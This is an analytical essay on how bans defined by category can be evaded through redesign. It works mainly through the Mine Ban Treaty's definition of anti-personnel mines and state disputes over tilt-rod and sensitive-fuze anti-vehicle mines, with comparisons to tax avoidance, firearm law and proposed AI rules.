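# Can bans on categories of AI use survive redesign around their definitions? Evidence from landmines and AI rules

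## What a ban on a category is, and how it can be gamed

The M-15 is an American anti-vehicle landmine. Its pressure plate takes between 158 and 338 kilograms to set off, so a truck can trigger it but a person standing on it does not. Soldiers can also fit the mine with a tilt rod, an upright stick that fires the mine when pushed over with about 1.7 kilograms of force. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) lists both figures in its table of stockpiled mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, so it is unclear whether the ban covers an M-15 with a tilt rod, which a person could set off.

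The answer depends on how the treaty defines its category. Several existing or proposed rules on artificial intelligence (AI) also target a defined category and face the same problem. The European Union prohibits a list of AI practices, the United States has restricted exports of computer chips above stated performance levels, and many governments want to ban autonomous weapons, which attack targets without further human action. Each rule must define what it forbids, which gives anyone barely covered by the definition a reason to make the small change that would put them outside it.

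### Two kinds of mine

A mine is an explosive charge that lies on or near the ground until a target sets it off. Its fuze senses the target and fires the charge. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode when a person touches it or comes near. An anti-vehicle mine is designed to be set off by a vehicle. According to *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), anti-personnel mines usually contain 10 to 250 grams of explosive and have a trigger pressure of 0.5 to 50 kilograms, while anti-vehicle mines usually contain 2 to 9 kilograms of explosive and have a trigger pressure of 100 to 300 kilograms.

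The ICRC's guide explains why the treaty bans only anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines threaten civilians less because they need a heavy load to set them off, armies lay fewer of them and they are easier to find. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition that pushed for the treaty, had a more basic objection to anti-personnel mines. Its *Why the Ban* argues that no technical change could enable such a mine to distinguish a soldier's footstep from a civilian's. That argument applies almost as well to anti-vehicle mines, which cannot distinguish an army truck from a bus. The campaign considered opposing anti-vehicle mines too but kept its focus on anti-personnel mines, according to Clarke (2017), *Anti-Vehicle Landmine Restrictions*. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), which clears mines of both kinds, wants states to ban both on the same terms. NPA's *Anti-Personnel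 Landmines and Anti-Vehicle Mines* points out that a single anti-vehicle mine often kills many people because vehicles carry many people.

So the line never ran between harmful mines and harmless ones. It marked off the weapon that enough states were willing to give up.

### Rules, standards and what each costs

The treaty is a bright-line ban, which forbids everything inside the category without weighing costs and benefits case by case. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Maslen and Herby (1998) report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that one state at the Oslo negotiations wanted to allow their use "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", and that the others refused because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. The proposal would have turned the ban into what lawyers call a standard,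 a general instruction that someone has to interpret afterwards in each case.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the effort that rules and standards require. A rule is harder to write than a standard, because lawmakers must settle its content in advance, but it is easier to use. Under a standard, everyone who wants to obey has to guess what a judge will later decide, and then the judge has to decide it. People can easily check a rule before they act, so they are more likely to follow it. But a rule fixed in advance will cover some conduct that does no harm and miss some that does.

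Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. This matters here because a ban can be absolute about everything inside a category and still be vague about where the category stops. The mine treaty bans the use of anti-personnel mines even in an emergency, but it sets no threshold in kilograms that would settle whether the M-15 counts as one.

Another drawback of an exact line is that it shows people what to avoid. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001), a study of tax and accounting in Britain and Australia, describes "creative compliance", which means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, British financial firms paid bonuses in shares because shares were exempt from national insurance, a payroll contribution. Parliament extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. The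 firms then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on a recognised exchange and which employees could turn into cash just as fast.

In her accounting example, company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. The law defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent held more than half the equity or controlled the make-up of the board. To avoid meeting this definition, a parent would take exactly half the shares and appoint half the directors, leaving the other half to its bank. It would then give its own directors two votes each and the bank's directors one, so that it controlled every decision while keeping the company's debts out of its accounts.

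A broader principle, the obvious remedy, can also be gamed. When Britain redefined a subsidiary by whether the parent actually exercised control, companies set up 50-50 joint ventures and argued that neither side controlled them. Principles are also slow to draft and awkward to apply. An accounting standard requiring companies to report the substance of their deals took nine years and four drafts, and the demand for guidance led to worked examples that some readers treated as new rules. The enforcement panel could override literal compliance when accounts were misleading, but by 2001 it had never used that power against creative accounting. McBarnet sees some value in a vague, untested power, since uncertainty about its reach may make companies more careful. That deterrent effect soon fades if regulators never use the power.

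### A model of gaming

The conduct a ban forbids only partly overlaps with the conduct that does the kind of harm it was meant to stop. The ban works as intended where the two overlap, and it overreaches where it forbids harmless conduct. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2023) studies how people responded to overreach during the Covid-19 lockdowns, when some broke the letter of the restrictions while keeping to their spirit. People game a ban through harmful conduct that falls outside the forbidden category.

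Definitional gaming means relabelling or redesigning a thing to get it out of a banned category while it goes on doing the harm. Some harmful things fall outside the category for other reasons. Negotiators may have left them out on purpose, as they did with ordinary anti-vehicle mines, or they may be older than the ban. The M-15 mine predates the treaty by decades, so its tilt rod was not added to escape the ban.

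When is that worth the trouble? Call the value that the redesigned thing keeps for its owner *k*, the cost of the redesign *r*, and the value of complying honestly *a*. The owner redesigns evasively when

*k* − *r* > *a*

In an example with invented numbers, an army values a newly banned mine at 100. A modified version that falls outside the definition would be worth 85 and cost 15 to develop. The best harmless substitute is worth 60. If the army kept using the banned mine, it would expect to lose 50 in penalties and damage to its reputation.

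| Option (all numbers invented) | Value kept | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign evasively | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Switch to the harmless substitute | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Break the ban openly | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The army redesigns, but its margin is only 10, so several modest changes would make it choose the substitute instead. An anti-avoidance clause, which brings altered mines back into the category, might force a more elaborate redesign costing 27 and cut the net value to 58. A better substitute, worth 75, would also be enough. So would a one-in-five chance that other states will treat the modified mine as banned and make it worthless, which lowers the expected value to 68, or 53 after the redesign cost. But if the penalty for open violation drops from 50 to 25, the army keeps the original mine, so gaming is in a sense a sign that a ban has some force.

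Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation*, model this formally for taxes. In their model a product has two characteristics, and a higher tax rate applies once one of them passes a fixed line. Buyers who already wanted something below the line change nothing. Those who wanted a little more than the line allows settle for products exactly at it, and those who want much more pay the higher tax. This suggests that under a ban, redesigns will cluster right beside the boundary, but the parties that value the forbidden feature most will not redesign. Since they can't pay a higher tax to keep the feature, they will break the ban, withdraw from it or fight for an exemption.

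### Three ways to draw the line

A design test classifies a thing by what its maker built or intended it to do. The treaty's phrase "designed to be exploded by" a person sets such a test. Under it, the M-15 is an anti-vehicle mine because its makers intended it for use against vehicles. The test is weak because the maker, or the army that bought the weapon, holds the best evidence of intention. Human Rights Watch records that Italy classed the MIFF, an air-delivered mine with a magnetic fuze, as an anti-personnel mine and scheduled it for destruction, while Germany, which stocked the same mine, had apparently decided it was not one.

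A function test classifies a product by what it does in use, regardless of its label or purpose. The ICBL reads the treaty this way and counts any mine that a person can set off unintentionally as an anti-personnel mine. On that reading, the M-15 with a tilt rod is banned. Function tests are harder to evade by changing a product's label or stated purpose, but someone has to run the trials and decide what counts as normal use.

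A threshold test depends on a measured number. Experts at an ICRC seminar in 2001 recommended a minimum trigger pressure of 150 kilograms for pressure-activated anti-vehicle mines. The M-15 mine's pressure plate meets that threshold at 158 kilograms, but its tilt rod would fall far short if the same figure applied to it. A threshold test must therefore also specify what to measure.

Drafters can combine the tests. American law, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) sets out, defines a machine gun as a weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". This definition combines a function test, a design test and an anti-avoidance clause, but it still left a gap. The federal firearms agency had classed spring-loaded bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire in rapid bursts, as machine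 guns. Manufacturers then developed one that used the shooter's forward pressure in place of the spring, Courthouse News reports, and a gunman in Las Vegas fired about nine rounds a second with a bump stock. But the Court held that these devices fall outside the definition. The majority's reason, quoted in Welty's *Supreme Court*, was that the shooter must still release and reset the trigger between shots. Congress had based its function test on the movement of the trigger rather than on the rate of fire that made the weapons dangerous.

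### Moves to watch for

Most evasive redesigns use one or more of these moves:

- Relabelling, often with a small physical change to support the new name. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, Gillitzer and colleagues note, a three-wheeled "motorcycle" appeared with benches for up to eight passengers.
- Going just under a number. American manufacturers avoided a tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or more by making them 17.9 inches long.
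- Using an exception. The mine treaty exempts anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tries to move or disarm the mine. That gives a maker a reason to describe a very touchy fuze as an anti-handling device.
- Bundling with something lawful. The United States asked the Oslo negotiators to permit containers holding anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines together, by treating the anti-personnel mines as anti-handling devices. They refused.
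- Adding a switchable mode. A Czech company offered the PD-Mi-PK mine at an arms fair in 2001. An operator can fire it by command, which keeps a human decision in the loop, or a user can rig it with a tripwire.
- Splitting a task or a product into parts that are each outside the category.

Splitting failed in at least one prominent case. Sellers of "ghost guns" supplied kits of unfinished parts and argued that a kit was not yet a firearm. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the law covers at least some of these kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The statute extends to weapons that someone can readily convert into working guns. This anti-avoidance wording worked because so little work remained for the buyer. An ordinary person could finish the frame of some kits "in minutes", according to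 the opinion as quoted in Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025).

### What gaming is not

Many redesigns are compliant, meaning that they remove the harm the ban was meant to prevent. France's defence ministry admitted that a person could unintentionally set off two of its anti-vehicle mines by breaking a thin wire, and it began studying a replacement mechanism that could tell vehicles from people. If the replacement works, the mines will fall outside the banned category because they no longer endanger people on foot. Compliant redesign can look much like gaming from the outside, since in both cases an engineer changes a fuze and a lawyer declares the result lawful. Stated intentions do little to distinguish the two, so it is better to compare the harm before and after the change.

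A state that openly lays banned mines, or that withdraws from the treaty and is no longer bound by it, is not disputing the definition, so better drafting won't stop it. Better drafting can even make violation or withdrawal more likely, because closing off a redesign removes an option that some parties would have preferred to either. In the invented example, the army had a substitute worth 60 to fall back on. If the substitute had been worth only 40, an anti-avoidance clause that blocked the redesign altogether would have made open violation, worth 50, the army's best choice.

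## How two treaties defined an anti-personnel mine

States defined an anti-personnel mine before the Mine Ban Treaty, when they amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in May 1996. The CCW is a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The definition in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) covers any mine "primarily designed to be exploded by" a person who touches it or comes near. Sixteen months later, the Mine Ban Treaty's negotiators in Oslo kept that wording but dropped "primarily" and added a sentence about anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. The National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* reprints the resulting definition.

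| Element | 1996 protocol | 1997 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the mine off | "primarily designed to be exploded by" a person's presence, proximity or contact | "designed to be exploded by" the same things |
| What the mine does | "will incapacitate, injure or kill one or more persons" | Same words |
| Anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices | Not mentioned | Not anti-personnel mines "as a result of being so equipped" |
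| What counts as a mine at all | A munition "placed under, on or near the ground" and designed to be exploded by a person or vehicle | A munition "designed to be placed" there and to be exploded by a person or vehicle |
| When an anti-handling device fires | When someone tries to tamper with the mine | Also when someone tries to "otherwise intentionally disturb" it |

The definition mattered less under the 1996 protocol than it does under the 1997 treaty. Under the protocol, an army may still use anti-personnel mines if they are detectable and either disable themselves after a time or lie inside a fenced and guarded area. The treaty requires the army to destroy any mine that meets the definition, usually within four years.

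### What "primarily" meant

On a plain reading, "primarily" exempts any mine whose main target is vehicles. The M-15 with its tilt rod would therefore be outside the 1996 definition.

Norway explained the deletion at a meeting of the treaty's parties in Bangkok in September 2003. It said that some countries had wanted the same definition in both treaties, but that there was strong support in Oslo for leaving the word out. Norway took the omission to mean that the treaty covers mines "functioning as anti-personnel mines" as well as those built mainly for that purpose, whatever a state calls them. The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a table of state positions, quotes the statement at length.

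States that join the 1996 protocol can attach declarations about how they understand it, and many used theirs to explain "primarily". Austria declared in July 1998 that the word only clarifies that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine because it has an anti-handling device. The Dutch government's treaty record for *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* shows that thirteen other states, including China, France, Germany and Israel, made almost the same declaration. Sweden's begins "It is the understanding of Ireland", which looks like a copying error. Ireland had filed its own in March 1997, half a year before Oslo, and the new sentence in the 1997 definition repeats the explanation nearly word for word.

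This weakens Norway's argument. If "primarily" only exempted mines with anti-handling devices, and the negotiators replaced it with a sentence that exempts the same mines, then deleting the word did not widen the definition. But this reading doesn't help the other side much either. It implies that the 1996 definition never exempted a mine because its main target was vehicles, and that it arguably always covered the tilt-rod M-15. The Netherlands came closest to stating this reading, declaring that "primarily" means "only" that mines with anti-handling devices are exempt. The other declarations leave room for the word to exempt other mines too.

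Pakistan, which has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, had a different concern because it makes anti-vehicle mines that use a small anti-personnel mine as the fuze. It applied a function test, declaring that such mines are not anti-personnel mines if they "do not explode on contact with a person". Human Rights Watch lists a trigger pressure of 180 to 300 kilograms for several of these mines, which falls to 10 kilograms if someone removes the pressure plate.

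### The working group in Oslo

The most detailed account of the negotiations on this article comes from Stephen Goose, deputy head of the ICBL's delegation, in an attachment to Human Rights Watch's 2002 backgrounder. On the opening day, 1 September 1997, the conference president, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, set up five working groups for the difficult articles. Thomas Hajnoczi, the Austrian ambassador mainly responsible for the draft treaty, chaired the one on definitions. About 28 governments, the ICBL and the ICRC attended its first meeting. Much of the argument Goose describes was about anti-handling devices, including the American attempt to have its mixed systems count as anti-handling devices.

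Hajnoczi reported to the full committee on 8 September. Australia then pointed out that a record of the proceedings would help later interpreters, and asked the committee to recognise a clear consensus on several points, including that the treaty prohibits anti-vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines. According to Goose, no delegation objected. The committee agreed to the whole article the next day.

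That silence is some evidence, because delegations did speak up when they wanted to keep a question open. Three days earlier, the United States had reserved the right to return to the wording on anti-handling devices. In January 2000, nine states, including Ireland, South Africa and Switzerland, also endorsed a Human Rights Watch summary of the negotiations that made the same point about anti-vehicle mines.

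Still, Goose was a party to the dispute when he wrote, and silence in Oslo did not necessarily mean agreement. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but Selebi never called a vote. The chairs judged where most delegations stood and moved on. A delegation that knew it was in the minority had little to gain from objecting to Australia's summary, except having its objection recorded. Velin also confirms that the negotiators left out "primarily", and she ranks the definition among the conference's hardest subjects. One senior source told her that some details on definition and verification "cut the line to Russia, China and India".

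### Design against function

The disagreement became public soon after the treaty took effect in 1999. Kaye and Solomon (2002), in *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, report that some governments and campaigners think the treaty covers any mine "capable" of being set off by a person, while others think it covers only mines "designed" for that.

Canada said in 2001 that its forces treat anti-tank mines with tilt rods as anti-personnel mines, because a person could set one off inadvertently. The Netherlands applied a similar test that year, counting any mine that explodes from a person's unintentional act as an anti-personnel mine, and urged other parties to check their stocks. The question also affected Norway's stocks, since Human Rights Watch lists it among the countries that stocked the M-15.

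New Zealand conceded more than its allies, accepting in 2004 that the design argument "may have a literal basis". But it objected that a state could lay excessively sensitive anti-vehicle mines that people set off, then defend itself by asserting that it had designed them for vehicles. New Zealand called this "a worrying loophole". Its statement described definitional gaming as a risk and did not accuse any state of it.

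The ICRC tried to show that the word "designed" itself supports the function test. In early 2002 it circulated a paper applying the basic rules of treaty interpretation to the definition. Austria endorsed the paper that May, quoting its conclusion that the ban applies to a mine, whatever its label, "if the design is such that it would detonate" through a person's presence or contact. A year later the ICRC told the parties that if a person can easily set off a mine, that is a result of its design, and that "design" does not mean intent or label.

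France disagreed, arguing in May 2003 that the definition excludes mines meant to explode near vehicles, and that defining a weapon by its effects goes against the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Intervention of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2003) answered that its test is based on how the mine works and so is not "effects based". But France did not defend relabelling. Its defence minister had written that January that the treaty would lose its substance if states kept real anti-personnel mines under names such as "anti-tank".

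Britain made the most careful case for the design test. It accepted that the 1997 definition is broader than the 1996 one, and that the treaty prohibits a mine if "any part of the design purpose" is for a person to set it off. But it refused to equate "designed to" with "capable of", which it said could cover every mine, "or indeed all munitions", that a person might set off in some rare circumstance. It dismissed "function as" as vague. Denmark shared this view. The Czech Republic went further in 2004, claiming that contact with a person can activate every mine that is not an anti-personnel mine. That seems exaggerated for a mine with a pressure plate that takes 158 kilograms to trigger.

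Britain's position shows a gap in Norway's argument. Deleting "primarily" widens the definition from a mine's main purpose to any of its purposes, but a further argument is needed to extend it to how a mine functions, regardless of purpose. Whether the definition covers the tilt-rod M-15 depends on that argument.

| Mine | Main purpose counts (1996, plain reading) | Any purpose counts (Britain) | Function counts (Norway, ICRC) |
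|---|---|---|---|
| M-15 with pressure plate only | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| M-15 with tilt rod | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Mine built mainly for vehicles but also for people | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Anti-personnel mine sold as an anti-tank mine | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The objection to "capable of" is a good one, but it does not quite apply to the ICRC's wording, which described mines that a person "easily" sets off or is "likely" to set off. That wording excludes freak accidents, but someone still has to decide how easy is too easy. Canada offered a figure of 150 kilograms for pressure fuzes, but the definition itself contains no number.

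### What the rules of interpretation support

States normally argue about a treaty's meaning under the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreement among the parties, including agreement shown by their practice. The negotiating history can confirm the resulting interpretation, or determine the meaning if the words remain ambiguous or lead to a manifestly absurd result.

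The ordinary meaning of "designed to" tends to support the design test, because the phrase usually refers to what the maker was aiming at. Nobody would say a window is designed to be broken by footballs, even though a football can break it. The ICRC could reply that "designed" should mean something else, because the treaty uses "intended" for the maker's aim when it defines an anti-handling device as one "intended to protect a mine". I would give this reply little weight, if only because the negotiators took "intended" from the 1996 text.

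Both sides can use the sentence on anti-handling devices. For France's side, its mention of mines designed for "a vehicle as opposed to a person" shows that the treaty sorts mines by design. The ICRC argued that the sentence is the only exemption for anti-vehicle mines, and that it applies only where the device fires on an intentional act. On this reading, the exemption does not cover a mine with a tripwire or tilt rod, because those fuzes attack a target and do not protect the mine, a point the ICBL also made. But an ordinary anti-vehicle mine without an anti-handling device needs no exemption, because it was not designed to be exploded by a person. The ICRC's argument works only for mines that already fall within the definition's opening sentence, and the two sides disagree about which mines those are.

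The treaty's purpose favours the function test. Its preamble aims to end the casualties that anti-personnel mines cause, mostly among civilians, and a mine with a tilt rod can kill a farmer who trips over it just as a small mine can kill one who treads on it. The ICRC called it absurd to forbid killing a person with a small charge but permit it with a much larger one. But the parties accepted a similar result when they left ordinary anti-vehicle mines lawful, knowing that these also kill civilians. Britain said in 2003 that nobody had shown the meetings any evidence that anti-tank mines with sensitive fuzes cause a significant humanitarian problem.

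The negotiating history also supports a reading based on function, mainly because of Australia's request, though, as noted above, it is uncertain who recorded the request and how much the silence meant.

These arguments make the function test the better reading for tripwires and tilt rods, but a poor one for mines that a person sets off only by chance. Germany told the CCW experts in 2003 that nobody can design a tilt rod so that a person will not, within reason, set off the mine. A maker who fits one anyway knows what it will do to people on foot, and a known and unavoidable result can reasonably be counted as part of the design. That argument is weaker if the maker did not expect the fuze to be so sensitive.

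No court has settled the question. The treaty lets one party ask another to explain its conduct. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a meeting of the parties can take up the matter, deciding by majority if consensus fails, and can send a fact-finding mission. A state that supported the function test could have used this procedure against a state that held tilt-rod mines. Landmine Monitor's *Ban Policy* (2010) reported that no party had yet formally invoked it over any compliance question.

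### Counting the states

The usual count of states' opinions, 24 to 4, comes from Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006), a fact sheet that Human Rights Watch prepared. The 24 states held that the treaty prohibits any mine that a person can set off unintentionally, regardless of its label or what it was designed to do. Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom held that the treaty does not apply to anti-vehicle mines at all.

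The count depends on who sorts the statements. The ICRC's table from the same month puts 22 states in the larger group and six in the smaller one, adding the Czech Republic and Sweden to the latter. Only 19 states are in the larger group in both the table and the fact sheet. The ICRC also describes the smaller group more loosely, as states that either think the treaty does not cover these mines or do not want to discuss them there. That description fits Japan better, since Japan said in 2003 that there was no common ground on the legal question and that the CCW was the more appropriate forum. Britain's position was also narrower than the fact sheet suggests, and it had already said in the CCW that tilt rods, tripwires and break wires were unacceptable on anti-tank mines.

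Germany is the most notable country to have adopted the function test. In 2003 it was leading the technical work on sensitive fuzes in the CCW, an approach Britain cited as the best way ahead. In November 2005 the German foreign ministry wrote to the ICBL that parties have to treat anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off accidentally as anti-personnel mines, and that "From our point of view, such mines are thus prohibited". According to the letter, Germany had already said this several times, including at a CCW meeting in March 2005, so the change may have been gradual. The ICRC's *The practical implementation of Article 2* (2009) mentions a further German update, and Landmine Monitor still counted Germany in the majority a year later.

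The majority then grew slowly. Landmine Monitor's *Ban Policy* (2009) counted 28 states to 5, and the following year's edition counted 29 to 5. The additions since 2006 were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Guatemala, Indonesia and Moldova, none of which had previously been opposed. The fifth opponent was the Czech Republic, though its position is somewhat uncertain. The ICRC's *Statement on Article 2* (2007) welcomed a Czech clarification as though the country had joined the majority, but the ICRC's own total of 24 out of 30 fits better if it had not, and Landmine Monitor continued to list it as opposed.

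By 2010 Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had all kept their stated positions, although France and the United Kingdom had removed tilt-rod fuzes from their stocks. The treaty had 156 parties by then, and 122 of them were on neither list. Far too many were silent for the majority's view to count as an agreement among the parties. Stated views also did not always match conduct, as Slovenia was in the majority while holding 8,228 mines with tilt rods.

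The ICRC gradually asked for less. In 2003 it wanted the parties to reach a common understanding within fifteen months, in time for their first review conference, and pointed out that they had negotiated the entire treaty in less time. In 2009 it asked the second review conference, "as a minimum", to note that states were still exchanging views and that their practice was still evolving. Landmine Monitor complained the next year that too few states were expressing a view.

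At least one state in the majority has since left the treaty. Estonia wrote in 2006 that states should not use mines with tripwires, break wires or tilt rods. The charity Humanity & Inclusion names Estonia among the five European states that decided to leave, and the charity's *how to defend the landmine treaty* reports that all five have now withdrawn.

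## Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

Technical experts from fourteen governments met in Geneva on 13 and 14 March 2001, at the ICRC's invitation, to discuss which fuzes on anti-vehicle mines a person can set off and whether makers could change them. They included Americans, although the United States had not joined the treaty. The meeting avoided the diplomats' ongoing legal dispute over the word "designed" by calling every mine other than an anti-personnel mine an anti-vehicle mine. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) takes the fuzes in turn and suggests non-binding "best practices" for each.

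| Fuze | How it works | What sets it off | What the experts recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure plate | A load pushes down on the mine | As little as 10 to 50 kg in some mines | Some experts: at least 150 kg, spread over a wide area where possible |
| Tripwire | A target pulls a wire hung across the road | A pull of 1 to 4 kg | Several experts: never as the only fuze; treat such mines as anti-personnel mines |
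| Breakwire | A target snaps a fine wire or crushes a fibre-optic cable | A person's step | Never as the only fuze; add a sensor that can tell vehicles from people |
| Tilt rod | A target pushes over an upright rod | 1.5 to 21 kg, tilting the rod by 20 to 36 degrees | Several experts: replace it with multiple sensors |
| Magnetic | A sensor measures nearby metal and changes in the magnetic field | A vehicle; in theory also a radio or a mine detector | Ignore any amount of metal smaller than a vehicle's; add a second fuze |
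| Acoustic | A sensor recognises a target's sound | Vehicle noise, possibly voices or footsteps | Ignore people; never use it alone |
| Seismic | A sensor picks up vibrations in the ground | Particular frequencies, in theory including footsteps | Ignore people; never use it alone |
| Infrared | A passive sensor detects heat; an active one works like an invisible tripwire | A warm object, or anything crossing the beam | Never use it alone; some experts: avoid active sensors |
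| Two or three sensors | One sensor checks what another has detected | A combination such as sound and magnetism | Wider use, where the aim is to tell vehicles from people |

An army that uses expensive mines mostly shares civilians' interest in keeping people on foot from setting them off. A magnetic mine is meant to destroy a tank worth millions, and its owner doesn't want to waste it on a passer-by carrying a little metal. It also shouldn't explode when a tank passes beside it, because a blast from the side would do little damage, so the maker sets the threshold high. The experts thought such a mine would almost certainly explode under a civilian car or tractor, but they had met to discuss people on foot, and they recommended no figure for the amount of metal. Human Rights Watch reports doubts about one magnetic mine, the Swedish-made FFV-028, because a mine detector might set it off.

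The experts knew of one mine with a passive infrared sensor that fires at people as well as vehicles, which they attributed to bad manufacturing. A ban based on what a mine is designed to do would probably not cover it, because nobody intended it to fire at people.

Tripwires were easy to condemn because the experts saw no particular military purpose for them on anti-vehicle mines. Tilt rods are harder to give up because they catch a vehicle anywhere along its width, whereas a pressure plate fires only if a wheel or track rolls over it. Rods also suit snow and ice, where battery-powered mines cause more trouble. Because the rod is a lever, a light push at the top fires the mine, while a push near the base takes much more force and may tip the whole mine over. One type has a stake that holds it in the ground, and similar stakes might let other makers design mines that need a harder push to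 fire. Even so, the experts found it difficult to imagine a tilt rod that a person could not set off but that still did its military job.

A fine breakwire also responds the same way to a person and a truck, and nobody can reset it remotely after it breaks. A fibre-optic cable recovers after being crushed, so manufacturers generally use it to activate a second sensor. By the time of the meeting, one country had reclassified a fine-wire mine as an anti-personnel mine and destroyed its stock, and a manufacturer had stopped developing another fine-wire mine.

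The meeting did not specifically discuss the scratch wire, a short flexible probe that scrapes along a vehicle's underside while electronics check the vibrations. Germany, Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom stocked a mine with that fuze, according to Human Rights Watch.

### The 150-kilogram floor

One argument for a minimum trigger pressure started from the lightest target an anti-vehicle mine might need to stop, which the experts took to be a dispatch rider on a motorbike. A soldier with a weapon and equipment weighs about 75 kilograms and a motorbike 100 to 150, so together they weigh 175 to 225 kilograms. A minimum of 150 kilograms is a little below that range and twice the weight of the equipped soldier alone.

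This calculation is rough because a motorbike's weight rests on two wheels. A mine under one wheel bears perhaps half the total, so many motorbikes would not set off a mine that needs 150 kilograms.

One objection was that if every mine had a known minimum pressure, enemies might build vehicles that stayed under it and make the mines useless. Reconnaissance vehicles can already redistribute their weight to cross soft ground, and sometimes they press on it less than a person does. Other experts accepted that such vehicles were possible (the ICRC report puts the ground-bearing pressure of the Rhodesian "Pookie" at only 2.5 kilograms), but they thought it highly unlikely that anyone would pay to rebuild an entire military transport fleet to get under a threshold for mines. In the model above, the redesign cost *r* was far too high.

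The floor would have required little change from most armies. In Human Rights Watch's table of stocks, the minimum trigger pressure is 150 kilograms for Germany's DM-11 and Italy's SB-81, 153 for France's ACPR F1, 157 for the American M-19 and 158 for the M-15. Armies held these mines before anyone proposed the floor, so their makers did not design them to get around it. The number may have appealed to the experts partly because so many mines already met it. Human Rights Watch identified only two parties, Brazil and Bulgaria, that reportedly held pressure mines able to go off below it.

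Weight alone is still a poor way to separate people from vehicles. In May 2001 the British group Landmine Action presented research with Loughborough University showing that a person who runs, skips or climbs down from a truck can press with far more than 150 kilograms. The pressure needed to set off a mine in the field can also differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure. Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005) cites German campaigners who found that corroded detonators had made the DM-21 fire below its standard 180 kilograms. The German military replaced the detonators.

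The area over which a load presses is a better clue to whether it is a vehicle or a person. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a tracked vehicle presses on the ground with 0.3 kilograms per square centimetre. A 75-kilogram person standing on one boot with a sole of 200 square centimetres presses harder, at about 0.38. But the track covers the whole of a round plate 30 centimetres across, or about 700 square centimetres, so it puts a load of 210 kilograms on the plate, while the person puts on only 75.

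A wide plate that measures only the total load would therefore separate those two easily, but it would have difficulty excluding a runner whose foot lands with a force of 200 kilograms. To exclude the runner, the fuze must also require the load to be spread over a wide area, since the runner's foot presses on only a small part of the plate.

The experts described a mine with a simple hydraulic fuze. A load of 150 to 200 kilograms must be spread over a 300-millimetre section to displace enough fluid to set off the charge. A large boot is about that long, so a person landing flat-footed might conceivably set it off. The experts claimed only that the mechanism can reduce the risk of a person setting off the mine.

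### Four mines under three tests

The table compares the hydraulic mine with the M-15 and two others. The TMRP-6, from the former Yugoslavia, has a pressure plate and a tilt rod with a hole for attaching a tripwire. Pakistan's P2 Mk 2, like some other anti-vehicle mines, uses a small anti-personnel mine as its fuze. The design test is Britain's version, which bans a mine if it is designed even partly for a person to set off. The function test is whether a person can easily set the mine off. The threshold test applies the 150-kilogram floor to every fuze.

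| Mine as laid | What fires it | Design test | Function test | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-15, plate only | 158–338 kg | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| M-15 with tilt rod | 1.7 kg | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| TMRP-6, plate only | 150–360 kg | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| TMRP-6 with tilt rod | 1.5 kg | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| TMRP-6 with tripwire on the rod | A light pull | Arguable | Inside | Inside |
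| Hydraulic mine | 150–200 kg over 300 mm | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| P2 Mk 2, complete | 180–300 kg | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| P2 Mk 2, plate removed | 10 kg | Arguable | Inside | Inside |

The TMRP-6's rod has a hole made for a tripwire, which counts against the mine under the design test, though the maker could reply that the wire was meant for vehicles. Removing the P2 Mk 2's plate exposes a small mine that its maker intended for use against people. A party to the treaty could not lawfully stockpile that small mine by itself.

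The entries in the threshold column depend on which fuzes the floor covers. The experts proposed it only for pressure fuzes, and if it is limited to those, every mine in the table with a rod or a tripwire moves outside the ban.

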